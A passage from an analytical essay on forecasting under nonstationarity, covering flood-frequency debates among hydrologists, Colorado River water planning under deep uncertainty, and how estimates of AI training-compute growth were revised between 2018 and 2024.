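Traditional stationary models can have the same fault, as Koutsoyiannis showed at the Boulder workshop with an example from the water supply of Athens. The recorded flow of the Boeoticos Kephisos, one of the rivers that supply the city, showed a clear downward trend up to 1987. In the drought of the next seven years, it averaged 44% of its earlier level. Koutsoyiannis treats both the decline and the drought as natural behaviour of a persistent process. A model that treated the years as independent would have made both look almost impossible.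 The critics therefore want to replace traditional models with stationary models that have long-term persistence, which give wider ranges.

Both conditions are hard to meet for climate change, at least for a particular river. Its mechanism is well established, but nobody can derive next century's floods at one gauge from it. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis say that climate projections must be reliable to improve a design, because unreliable ones add bias as well as random error. Validation is also difficult because, as Milly and colleagues point out, there is no second globe to experiment on, and the climate signal is too slow and weak to observe well before people have to manage it.

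They reply that reliability is a matter of degree. Engineers don't have a perfectly reliable model of urbanization either, but they still allow for it. If a process is real but poorly understood, assuming it has no effect is also a guess, and usually a bad one. So the two conditions are a sensible standard for putting a particular curve into a design, but too strict for deciding whether to take a possible change seriously.

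AI forecasters should find the second condition easier to meet than hydrologists do. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a year or two of new data is enough to test a forecast, whereas a forecast for a river may need several decades of data.

### The cost of an extra parameter

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis also object on statistical grounds that choosing between a constant average and a trend is an ordinary trade-off between bias and variance. A model with a trend has to estimate a slope as well as an average. If the trend is real, including it removes a bias, but the error in the estimated slope adds variance.

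For a straight-line trend with independent errors, the trade-off has a surprisingly simple answer. Let β be the true slope, σ the typical scatter around the line and n the number of years. Let S be the sum of the squared distances of those years from the middle of the record. For a date d years from the middle, the mean squared errors of the two estimates are:

Average of the record: σ²/n + β²d²

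Fitted line: σ²/n + σ²d²/S

Since d² multiplies the second term in both, it doesn't affect which is smaller. The fitted line is better whenever β is larger than σ/√S, the standard error of the slope. A trend is therefore worth extending any distance ahead if its true size is more than one standard error, *provided that the trend continues*.

Under the usual test, a trend is significant if its estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. If the true slope is one standard error, the test detects it only about one time in six. A forecaster who ignores every non-significant trend will therefore ignore some that would have improved the forecast. This supports Milly and colleagues' worry about missed changes, although in practice the forecaster doesn't know the true slope and has to guess which trends are real.

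Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, concentrate on the proviso, which is the harder problem. A nonstationary flood model assumes that the same pattern of change will hold for a structure's whole design life. If an analyst infers the trend from the data rather than from a mechanism, the form of the trend is also uncertain. Serinaldi and Kilsby reworked three published examples (Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North in North Dakota and Minnesota, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey) and added confidence intervals to the estimates. Once they included the uncertainty about the trend's form, the nonstationary models could be no more accurate or credible than stationary ones. A badly chosen trend can even give physically inconsistent results. When the trend comes only from the data, they recommend a stationary model that allows for persistence and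 reports its uncertainty in full.

Milly and colleagues agree that extra parameters add variance, but ask whether planners should ignore climate change just because it is hard to quantify. They also agree with Serinaldi and Kilsby that its effect would be difficult to find in river records alone. They would estimate the trend by combining climate theory, models, river data and expert opinion. The estimate would then depend less on a short record but more on climate and hydrological models, which they call "uncertain and insufficiently tested".

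### Updated stationarity

Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, ran the out-of-sample test that this argument needed. They took 1,250 US records of the largest flow in each year and split each record in half. They fitted their models to the first half and judged them by how well they predicted the second. Every model used the log-Pearson Type III distribution, a curve with three parameters that is standard for US floods. The models differed in what they assumed about those parameters:

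- The *stationary* model keeps them constant.
- The *nonstationary* model lets them follow a trend and extends the trend through the second half.
- The *updated stationary* model fits the same trend, then takes the values at the end of the first half and holds them fixed.

The stationary model was best overall, and extending the trend was rarely best. But where physical changes in the watershed, such as those from human activity, had affected floods during the first half, the updated stationary model was strongly preferable to the other two. Luke and colleagues recommend it for estimating current flood risk in such watersheds.

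A conference version of the study, *Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models* (Luke, Sanders and colleagues, 2015), compared only the stationary and nonstationary models, using 1,548 records. The stationary model did better for about 70% of the records with a trend, but the nonstationary model always did better when the trend was more than 55 years long. The later paper is less favourable to extending trends. However, the nonstationary model also did markedly better when the researchers looked for change in the share of rainfall that runs off the land rather than in the floods themselves. This is some evidence for Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's first condition, because a change in runoff is closer to a mechanism than a trend in flood peaks is.

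An invented river helps to explain why the compromise works. Suppose an engineer has 50 years of flood peaks and wants to know the average flood 25 years after the record ends. The peaks have a typical scatter of σ around their average. If there is a trend, the average rises by 0.02σ a year, or about one σ over the whole record. These are the typical errors of the three methods, in units of σ:

| What the river does | Average of the record | Trend extended | Trend's last value held fixed |
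|---|---|---|---|
| Has no trend | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Keeps rising | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Rises, then levels off when the record ends | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Holding the last value fixed is never the worst choice. Extending the trend is best only if the river keeps rising, and even then the advantage is small. The advantage would grow over a longer horizon, because the fixed value would fall further behind.

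Berton and Rahmani (2025), in *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, support a related method that splits a US flood record at a single shift. These results don't show that updated stationarity will be enough for the next 50 years. The second halves of Luke and colleagues' records come from a period when the effect of warming on most US floods was still hard to detect, so their test is only weak evidence of how the models would perform if that effect became large.

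The method also has to be adapted for AI. Holding the latest *level* fixed would mean forecasting no further progress, which would be absurd for a quantity that has been doubling every few months. The closest counterpart is to hold the latest *growth rate* fixed. A forecaster who thinks growth has sped up would use the faster rate but not assume further acceleration. Luke and colleagues' results for rivers can't show that this works for AI, but it seems a reasonable default when nobody knows why the growth rate changed and there are enough recent data to estimate the new rate.

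### What US agencies do now

The standard US method for estimating flood odds still assumes stationarity. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency (Bulletin 17C)* (US Geological Survey, 2019) describes the method for rivers with at least ten years of records, but does not cover those where reservoirs, changes in the watershed or "hydrologic nonstationarities" have appreciably altered the floods. An engineer who finds such changes therefore has to choose another method and justify it.

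This gap dates back to at least 2010, when a working group was preparing changes to the previous edition, from 1982. Olsen and colleagues record that the group did not plan to suggest any method for nonstationarity. At the same workshop, Webb reasonably argued for caution because agencies need methods that engineers understand, accept and apply in the same way across the country. A common method, even a flawed one, lets agencies compare flood risks in two states. The Geological Survey has since been re-examining the assumption of stationarity, for example in *Flood-frequency analysis in the Midwest* (2023). In Britain, *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* already offers practitioners tools for nonstationary analysis.

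US rainfall guidance has moved further from assuming stationarity. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes the rainfall statistics that engineers use to design infrastructure, and the next edition, Atlas 15, uses a nonstationary method. NOAA originally planned two volumes, one to estimate present-day rainfall, allowing for trends in the historical data, and one to project future rainfall using climate models. A pilot version for Montana included both.

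The Daily Herald reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of the second volume in spring 2025, and that work on the climate projections then stopped for months. Slides from NOAA (2025) describe a full release with only one volume, containing present-day estimates. *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the floodplain managers' association ASFPM, gave 2026 as the scheduled release year for the final estimates for the lower 48 states.

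A one-volume Atlas 15 is close to updated stationarity, since it uses past trends to estimate today's rainfall but doesn't extend them into the future. This is defensible for estimating current risk, but a culvert built today may still be in use in 2070, and its designer would have no official national estimate of rainfall for that year.

### Where the two sides agree

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would model the effect of a known dam or a growing city, and both want agencies to keep measuring rivers. They also accept that even a nonstationary model needs a stationary random part. Neither would design a dam from the output of a climate model alone, which Milly and colleagues call a "far-fetched idea" they never proposed. Milly and colleagues also share Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's aim of combining physical models with statistics.

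They still disagree about what to do when there is good reason to expect change but no reliable formula for it. The critics would keep the old average and widen the range, while Milly and colleagues would include an uncertain trend. Suppose the physics suggests that a river's floods will grow by 0 to 20%. A stationary model with extra spread is centred on today's floods, whereas a model with an uncertain trend is centred on floods 10% larger. If a dam has to survive the upper end of the range, the two models may lead to similar designs. But if a city designs hundreds of storm drains for the middle of the range, the stationary model will make most of them too small.

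Some of the disagreement is also about climate science. In the Boulder paper, Koutsoyiannis calls "climate change" an unscientific term because the climate has always changed. This is a poor argument, since past natural changes don't prevent people from causing another one now, and the physical evidence for human-caused warming doesn't depend on the climate otherwise staying constant. The statistical objections are much better and don't rely on this argument.

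Matalas also argued that water systems have spare capacity and operators can adapt them, so a system designed for stationary flows may cope with a trend for some time. The 2015 reply doesn't answer this argument, though it applies less well to regions that, as the 2008 article noted, have little infrastructure to fall back on. Planners can study how much change a given system can absorb as an engineering question, without first agreeing on the probability of each future.

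## The Colorado River: planning for conditions outside the record

In 1922, after about two decades of flow measurements, seven US states agreed to divide the Colorado River. Those decades turned out to be unusually wet, and since 2000 the river has carried about a quarter less water than the negotiators expected. Its managers now study how much change the system can absorb before they debate how likely that change is, which is roughly the approach that follows from Matalas's argument.

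The river supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland, according to the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams (*Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead*, 2026). Most of the stored water sits in two reservoirs, Lake Powell behind Glen Canyon Dam and, further downstream, Lake Mead behind Hoover Dam. Hydrologists estimate the river's *natural flow* at Lees Ferry, Arizona, between the two reservoirs. Natural flow is the amount of water that would pass if nobody upstream stored or used any. They measure it in million acre-feet (maf). An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,233 cubic metres.

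### A wet sample, then a warmer river

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 gave 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin states and 7.5 maf to the Lower Basin states, which could increase their use by another 1 maf. A 1944 treaty allotted Mexico 1.5 maf a year. These amounts add up to 16.5 maf a year, not counting the Lower Basin's additional 1 maf.

The negotiators assumed an average flow of about 16.4 million acre-feet a year. The gauge at Lees Ferry dates only from 1921, so they relied on measurements from farther downstream. Eric Kuhn and John Fleck argue in *Science Be Dammed* (2019) that lower estimates were available in the 1920s and that officials ignored them, so bad luck probably doesn't fully explain the overestimate.

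But the negotiators could easily have overestimated the flow by chance, even if the river was stationary. *Updated streamflow reconstructions for the Upper Colorado River Basin* (Woodhouse, Gray and Meko, 2006) reports that natural flow from 1906 to 1995 averaged 15.2 maf, with a standard deviation of 4.3 maf and a correlation of 0.25 between neighbouring years. With that correlation, 20 years of data are equivalent to about 12 independent years, and the standard error of their average is about 1.2 maf. An estimate of 16.4 maf is therefore only about one standard error above the 1906–1995 average.

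The flow has since fallen much further:

| Period | Average natural flow (maf a year) |
|---|---|
| Assumed in 1922 | about 16.4 |
| 1906–1999 | 15.2 |
| 1988–2024 | 13.0 |
| 2000–2024 | 12.4 |
| 2016–2025 | 12.1 |
| 2017–2026 (estimate) | 11.5 |

The river's statistics alone don't prove this is a lasting change. The drop after 1999 is about 2.2 standard errors, assuming the flows have only short memory. As at Aswan, allowing for long memory or for the search over dates would make the drop less significant.

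The better evidence is physical. Warmer air dries out soil and plants, so less of the same rain and snow reaches the river. Udall and Overpeck (2017), in *The twenty-first century Colorado River hot drought and implications for the future*, attributed a sixth to a half of the 2000–2014 decline to higher temperatures, with a central estimate of a third. Milly, who led the 2008 critique of stationarity, later estimated with Krista Dunne that the river loses about 9.3% of its flow per degree Celsius of warming (*Colorado River flow dwindles*, 2020), mainly because a shrinking snowpack reflects less sunlight and the extra energy evaporates more water. Udall and Overpeck's period was 0.9°C warmer than the twentieth-century average, which by this estimate would reduce the flow by about 1.3 maf a year, a little under half of the drop since 1999. The rest of the drop is mostly due to lower rain and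 snowfall, which may or may not recover.

The river's planners have two separate problems, a short record and a warming climate. A longer record would have corrected most of the error of 1922, but it doesn't account for warming. It can even make the forecast worse, because averaging in the cooler twentieth century raises the estimate of future flow.

### Extending the record with tree rings

In dry country a tree's growth depends mostly on moisture, so wide rings tend to mark years of high river flow. Woodhouse and colleagues used trees from 62 sites, typically taking two cores from each of at least 15 trees per site. They matched each ring to a calendar year, removed the gradual change in ring width that comes with age, and averaged the trees at each site. Using data from 1906 to 1995, they fitted a regression that predicts flow at Lees Ferry from ring widths, then applied it to rings going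 back to 1490. One version used only seven sites and explained 81% of the variation in flow. To check for overfitting, they fitted the regression to half the years and tested it on the other half.

Woodhouse and colleagues confirmed that the states had divided the river on the basis of one of the wettest periods in five centuries. They also found droughts more severe than any in the gauge record. Meko, Woodhouse and colleagues (2007), in *Medieval drought in the upper Colorado River Basin*, went back to 762 and found an even worse drought in the mid-1100s. Flow averaged more than 15% below normal for 25 years, and there were no very wet years for about six decades.

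By comparison, the river's flow over the 25 years from 2000 to 2024 was about 15% below the average since 1906. The current drought is therefore not far outside the river's natural range, and its size alone is weak evidence of warming. But a drought like the medieval one could happen again, now that warming has already reduced the river's flow.

Reconstructed flows vary less than real flows because the regression captures only part of the variation. In the version with seven sites, their standard deviation is about 90% of the true one, so a planner who uses them directly will underestimate the extremes. The method also assumes that the relationship between tree rings and flow has stayed constant, which is itself a stationarity assumption. At three of the four gauges that Woodhouse and colleagues studied, trees in recent decades had grown more than the river's flow would suggest, so the relationship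 may be shifting.

AI forecasters can't extend their record in this way, because there were no frontier language models in the Middle Ages, or even in 2010.

### Generating sequences that never happened

A reservoir's water supply depends on the order of wet and dry years as much as on their average flow. Ten dry years in a row can empty a reservoir, while the same ten years scattered over a century may cause no shortage. Hydrologists therefore generate synthetic sequences of flows and run each one through a computer model of the reservoirs.

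The simplest method reuses the record almost unchanged. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a set of 36 sequences based on the 36 years from 1988 to 2023. The first sequence starts with the flow of 1988, the second with the flow of 1989, and so on, and each returns to 1988 after it reaches 2023. No year is drier than the driest in the record, and the only new combinations of years occur where 1988 follows 2023.

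Drawing years at random produces new combinations but loses the tendency of dry years to cluster. Suppose yearly flows average 15.2 maf, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the years are independent, a given decade has about a 0.6% chance of averaging 11.8 maf or less, as 2012–2021 did. If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.25, the chance rises to about 2.4%, even though the average and spread of yearly flows are the same.

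A third method takes the pattern of wet and dry years from tree rings and the size of the flows from another source. The Bureau used 112 climate-model projections as that source and made 50 sequences from each. It also used 100 sequences made by reshuffling the flows of a severe drought from 1576 to 1600.

Researchers at Utah State University noticed that none of the Bureau's sets combined a long decline with large swings from year to year, so they built one. They started with flows from 1931 to 2020 and arranged them to follow wet and dry patterns from tree rings. They then extended the observed rise in temperature, estimated its effect on runoff, and increased the variability. In the middle sequence of this set, average flow falls from 13.4 maf in 2027–2039 to 12.1 maf in the 2050s. The method still extrapolates a trend, but the trend is in temperature, which affects the river through a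 known mechanism. The method therefore partly meets Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's first condition.

### Finding extremes in climate models

Synthetic sequences mostly rearrange or rescale flows from observed or reconstructed records. A climate model can instead produce new weather from physical equations, so hydrologists can use it to look for extremes that are possible today but haven't happened yet.

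Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) did this for British rain in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*. In the winter of 2013–14 a series of storms brought record rainfall to south-east England and flooded the Thames valley. They wanted to know whether anyone could have seen it coming. The method has three steps:

1. Run a climate model many times over recent winters, starting each run from slightly different conditions. Each run is a winter that could have happened. This gave them about a hundred times as much data as the observations.
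2. Check that the simulated rainfall has the same average, spread and general shape as the observed rainfall.
3. Count how often the simulated rainfall exceeds the observed record.

They found a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the existing record in south-east England. If winters are independent, that is about a 52% chance over ten years. Including several other regions of England and Wales raised the chance of a record somewhere to 34% each winter. A planner in 2013 who looked only at the observations would have had no example of such a month, though the model simulated many.

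The second step is the weak point because it can only test the model on ordinary winters, while the method is meant to study extreme ones. A model can reproduce the average and spread of rainfall and still get the worst storms wrong. The results also describe the current climate, so they need updating as it warms. But the method is based on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable simulator of AI research that could be run a thousand times from 2020 to see how often progress stalls.

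### Estimating an upper limit

Dams can also fail because of too much water. In 1983 heavy inflows forced operators to use the spillway tunnels at Glen Canyon Dam, and the water tore large holes in the tunnels' concrete lining. For dams whose failure would kill people, US engineers have traditionally designed for the *probable maximum precipitation*. This is the greatest depth of rain they consider physically possible at a place for a given duration and storm area.

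Engineers usually start with a large historical storm and estimate how much rain it would have produced if the air had held as much moisture as it plausibly could. Suppose a storm dropped 300 mm of rain when the air above held the equivalent of 50 mm of water. If the plausible maximum for that place and season is 65 mm, they multiply the rainfall by 65/50 and get 390 mm. They repeat this for other large storms, including some from nearby areas with similar weather, and take the highest result.

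This method still depends on the record. A short list of storms may not include the most efficient one, and the maximum moisture also comes from past observations. Warming changes that maximum because air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree Celsius, so two degrees would raise the 390 mm in the example to about 447 mm. Slater and colleagues cite a global analysis in which extreme rainfall had increased at about two-thirds of stations.

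In 2024 the US National Academies recommended, in *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*, that probable maximum precipitation no longer be defined as a fixed physical limit. They proposed defining it as a depth of rain with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded in a stated period of climate. In the long run they want NOAA to estimate it with large sets of high-resolution model simulations, much like Thompson and colleagues' approach. The change is sensible because no one knew how to calculate the absolute limit in the old definition, and believing in such a limit may have made engineers feel safer than they should have.

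### Decision scaling

All these methods produce possible futures, but planners still have to decide how to use them. The traditional approach runs climate projections through a model of the river to get a range of outcomes. That range is often too wide to help planners choose what to do.

*Decision scaling* (Brown, Ghile and colleagues, 2012) reverses the usual order by leaving climate projections until last. The planner first decides what counts as failure, then varies the conditions that could cause it, such as average flow and drought length, without regard to their likelihood, and maps where the plan fails. The planner then uses climate projections to estimate how likely the failing conditions are.

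In a hypothetical example, a town uses 80 units of water a year from a river that brings in 100 in an average year. Its reservoir can store 100 usable units and is full when a drought begins. During a drought, inflow is 30% below the long-term average at that time. The town's water supply fails if the usable storage runs out.

If the long-term average stays at 100, the inflow in a drought year is 70 and the reservoir loses 10 units a year. If the average falls by 20%, the inflow in a drought year is 56 and the loss is 24. This table shows the storage left at the end of a drought:

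| Fall in average inflow | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 10% | 49 | 15 | fails |
| 20% | 28 | fails | fails |
| 30% | 7 | fails | fails |

A 10% fall is harmless in a three-year drought but disastrous in an eight-year one. For the town to survive a five-year drought, the threshold is a fall of exactly 14%. None of these calculations requires a climate forecast.

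Now suppose the town can repair its leaking pipes for $5 million, which would reduce its use from 80 to 72. The threshold for a five-year drought then rises from 14% to 26%. Two experts disagree about the climate:

| | Chance of a fall over 14% | Chance of a fall over 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 25% | 5% |
| Expert B | 60% | 20% |

If a five-year drought is certain to come and running out of water would cost $50 million, the repairs are worth $10 million according to A and $20 million according to B. The town should repair its pipes whichever expert is right. Their disagreement would matter only if the repairs cost between $10 million and $20 million.

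The main advantage of this method is that it shows which disagreements about the future affect the decision, and many of them don't. Someone forecasting AI progress could likewise ask how much growth would have to slow before a plan that depends on it fails.

### How the Bureau tested the river's new rules

The rules for sharing water shortages and operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead date from 2007 and expire in 2026. They didn't cut water use enough to stop both reservoirs from falling. The Bureau of Reclamation now partly blames its earlier probability forecasts, which "did not convey the actual risks facing the system". For the new rules, it used *decision making under deep uncertainty*, a method closely related to decision scaling. Deep uncertainty means that experts can't agree on the probabilities. The Bureau first used the method in a 2012 study of the basin with the RAND Corporation.

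It assembled 400 sequences of future flow from the sources above:

| Source | Sequences |
|---|---|
| Flows of 1988–2023 | 36 |
| Newer climate-model projections | 64 |
| Utah State's decline with large swings | 100 |
| Reshuffled drought of 1576–1600 | 50 |
| Older climate projections in tree-ring order | 150 |

The Bureau kept the first three sets whole. From the last two, it chose sequences with an algorithm that fills gaps by repeatedly picking the sequence most different from those already chosen. Average flows over 2027–2060 range from about 8 to 20 maf, and more than a quarter of the sequences are drier than 2000–2024.

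The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains the tests in the draft study. The Bureau combined each sequence with three starting reservoir levels to make 1,200 futures, and simulated every proposed plan in all of them. It then calculated each plan's *robustness*, which is the share of futures in which the plan meets a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet. (Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate power and may not release water reliably.) The Bureau also identified each plan's *vulnerability*, the set of conditions in which it fails, by using an algorithm to find the flow statistic and threshold that best separate successes from failures.

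These are the final study's results for Lake Powell. The cuts are the largest yearly reductions in deliveries from Lake Mead that the Bureau modelled, including assumed cuts to Mexico:

| Plan | Largest cut (maf) | Ten-year average flow at which failure becomes likely (maf) | Futures with no failure, 2027–2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 19.6 | 4% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 11.9 | 19% |
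| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 12.5 | 35% |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 10.1 | 58% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 9.3 | 81% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 8.1 | 94% |

The plans that best protect Lake Powell release less water from it in dry years, so less reaches Lake Mead, and farms and cities downstream face larger cuts. If the ten-year average drops below 10 maf, no plan works well. Even under the three most protective plans, Lake Mead is in about half of all months or more below 975 feet, which is close to the level at which Hoover Dam stops generating power.

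A single threshold is easy to understand but only approximate, and the two measures don't always agree. Basic Coordination can withstand a slightly drier decade than Supply Driven, but it succeeds in fewer futures. This may be partly because the measures cover different periods. A ten-year average also leaves out the order of the years.

The Bureau compares each threshold with the historical record. Its preferred plan fails at about 10.1 maf, and the driest decade on record, 2012–2021, averaged 11.8. The Bureau concludes that failure by 2036 is "reasonably unlikely", in part because such conditions have never occurred. This argument is surprising because the study adopted its method in response to the river repeatedly leaving its historical range. Continuing the current rules would probably let Lake Mead fall below 975 feet in a decade that averages 11.6 maf or less. No decade through 2025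 was that dry, but 2017–2026 apparently is, since the study estimates that it will average about 11.5 maf and become the new driest decade.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the assumed average. Suppose that flows follow a bell curve, with the same relative spread and the same correlation between years as in the twentieth century. These are the chances that a given decade averages 10.1 maf or less:

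| Long-term average flow | Chance |
|---|---|
| 15.2 maf (1906–1999) | about 1 in 700 |
| 12.4 maf (2000–2024) | about 1 in 20 |
| 11.5 maf (estimate for 2017–2026) | about 1 in 7 |

The first row shows the chance a planner would get by assuming that twentieth-century conditions will continue, and the second uses a form of updated stationarity. The third may be too pessimistic because it treats one very dry decade as normal. If warming continues, a chance between the last two rows seems reasonable to me, and that is a high chance of failure for a system that serves 40 million people.

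### Does the choice of range decide the result?

The Bureau no longer assigns probabilities to futures, but it still chooses which futures to test, and a plan's score depends on that choice. A critic can object that this still involves guesswork, only at a different step. The Bureau criticizes traditional risk percentages as "highly sensitive to the set of traces used", and the percentages in its own robustness tests have the same problem.

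The Bureau of Reclamation also removed 996 of the 5,600 sequences in its largest pool because they were too wet, and applied no similar filter to dry ones. It says these "dubious high flows" came from the older climate models and would have shifted the whole set. That may be right, but removing them is a judgement about likelihood, which the method is supposed to avoid. Suppose the Bureau had added 100 wet sequences to its 400, and that Lake Powell never fell too low in any of them under either the preferred plan or Maximum Operational Flexibility. The preferred plan would look noticeably safer, with its score rising from 58% to 66%, even though neither the plan nor the river had changed. The score for Maximum Operational Flexibility would rise only from 94% to 95%.

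The best reply is that the ranking and the thresholds are more stable than the percentages. In this example the order of the plans stays the same. In general, if one plan succeeds in every future in which another does, and in some others too, it will never rank lower, whatever the mix. The thresholds depend less on the mix because they describe where a plan fails, and not how many of the tested futures lie there. To find them, the range only has to be wide enough to include the point of failure, so testing a few absurdly dry futures does little harm. (The mix still has some influence, because the Bureau sets each threshold so that about 90% of the futures it classes as successes really are successes.)

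I think this reply works for comparing plans but not for choosing one. Maximum Operational Flexibility protects Lake Powell down to a ten-year average of 8.1 maf, but it requires very large cuts. The Bureau prefers a plan that protects it only down to 10.1 maf, with smaller average cuts. Whether the extra protection justifies the larger cuts depends on how likely a decade averaging between 8.1 and 10.1 maf is, so choosing a plan requires estimating probabilities. Brown and colleagues include them too, though they leave them until last.

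### Where the process stands

The seven states negotiated for years without agreeing on new rules. A draft study followed in January 2026, then the final study on July 31 and a decision on August 21 to adopt the preferred plan, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that both reservoirs had reached record lows in the weeks before the decision.

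The plan is a ten-year framework that sets outer limits, such as cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year in the Lower Basin. Within those limits, the government expects to issue new operating rules every two years through 2036. It originally intended to adopt rules for about 20 years, but shortened the period because the states couldn't agree. Rules that last a shorter time also suit a river that nobody can forecast well, because officials can revise them every two years. However, farmers and cities know less about how much water they will have in 2032.

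The first rules, which cover 2027 and 2028, raise Arizona's cuts by 48%, to 760,000 acre-feet a year, or roughly 27% of its supply from the river (ABC15, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, 2026). California and Nevada also face steep cuts, while Colorado, in the Upper Basin, faces no mandatory cuts (KUNC, *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules*, 2026).

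Nevada sued over the plan, and in October Arizona asked to join the case (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). Arizona argues that making the Lower Basin bear the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond to Arizona's challenge (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

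## Training compute: a growth rate that was revised

The negotiators who divided the Colorado River in 1922 mistook the flow of two wet decades for the river's normal flow. AI forecasters had a similar problem with training compute, but new data revealed it within three years.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. A two-year doubling time, as in Moore's law, would have given only sevenfold growth. OpenAI thought it worth preparing for systems far beyond those of 2018 in case the trend continued, but didn't promise that it would.

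The first and last systems are enough to reproduce the headline figure. Growth of 300,000-fold is 18.2 doublings, and 61 months passed between the two systems, so each doubling took about 3.4 months. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much compute, the same calculation would give 4.1 months, so the result depends heavily on which systems are chosen. According to the original caption, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, they are selected results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate.

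### Early doubts

Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gave a good reason to doubt that such growth could last. As *On AI and Compute* recounts, Carey pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy was growing around 4 to 12 times more slowly than the trend. Most of the growth therefore came from companies spending more, and budgets can't grow that fast for long.

By a rough calculation, training runs would soon have become too expensive to stay on the 3.4-month doubling trend. AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million. If the price of compute halved every two years, a run on that trend in October 2020 would have cost about $19 billion. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, cost around $4.6 million.

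By 2021 the trend no longer held. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while the old trend implied about 550 times as much.

### How the three eras were identified

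*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems, compared with the 15 in OpenAI's analysis. A system qualified if, for example, it had more than 1,000 citations or made an important advance on the state of the art. The researchers relied partly on their own judgement for systems since 2020, because these had had little time to gather citations.

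They divided the history of compute into three eras:

- Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law.
- From 2010, as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) spread, it doubled about every six months.
- From late 2015, a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with AlphaGo. These used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary models, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

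The researchers first picked out the very large models by eye, then looked for a rule that would select the same models automatically. For each model, they calculated how many standard deviations the logarithm of its compute was from the average for models published at about the same time. They counted a model as large-scale if it was published in 2016 or later and was at least 0.76 standard deviations above that average. They then fitted a straight line to each group on a log scale. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between a half and two.

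The rule doesn't show that the large models are a separate group. In a normal distribution, about 22% of values are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. Of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022, 19 (24%) were above that threshold, so a single broad trend could have produced a similar share. Sevilla and colleagues write that they are not confident in the distinction. The exact threshold matters less. In one comparison, lowering it to 0.54 raises the number of large models from 20 to 32 but lengthens their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

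The change around 2010 is better supported, because the slopes before and after it differ by a factor of almost four. Starting the second era in 2012 instead barely changes the result.

### How the choice of data moves the slope

The same data set gives very different doubling times depending on the dates and the models:

| Models | Period | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
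| All | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| Large-scale only | Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | 3.0 | 2.1–3.5 |
| All | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| Large-scale only | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 8.7 | 5.4–14.6 |
| All | Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 |

Growth over the whole period is slower than in either half because the fitted line for the first half ends at about 10²¹ operations, while the line for the second half starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. This drop reflects a change in the data set, not a sudden cut in companies' training runs. The data set has twice as many models from the second half as from the first, many of them small, and a change in the mix of models can alter a trend by itself.

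In May 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that counts the 2022 paper as its earlier work, repeated the analysis with about three times as many models. It recommended a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year. It also replaced the 0.76 rule with a simpler one, under which a model is frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out. The old rule would have given 3.7-fold yearly growth since 2010, and the new one gives 5.3-fold.

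The estimated growth rate also depends heavily on two systems, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which are unlike most modern models because they used most of their compute to play simulated games. If the trend line can change slope but not jump, frontier growth after early 2018 is 3.3-fold a year with these systems included and 4.2-fold without them. If the line can also jump, the rate without them is 4.8-fold. Over four years, the lowest of these rates gives about 120-fold growth and the highest about 540-fold. The data can't settle whether the line jumped, because without the two outliers the BIC scores of the two versions differ by less than two points.

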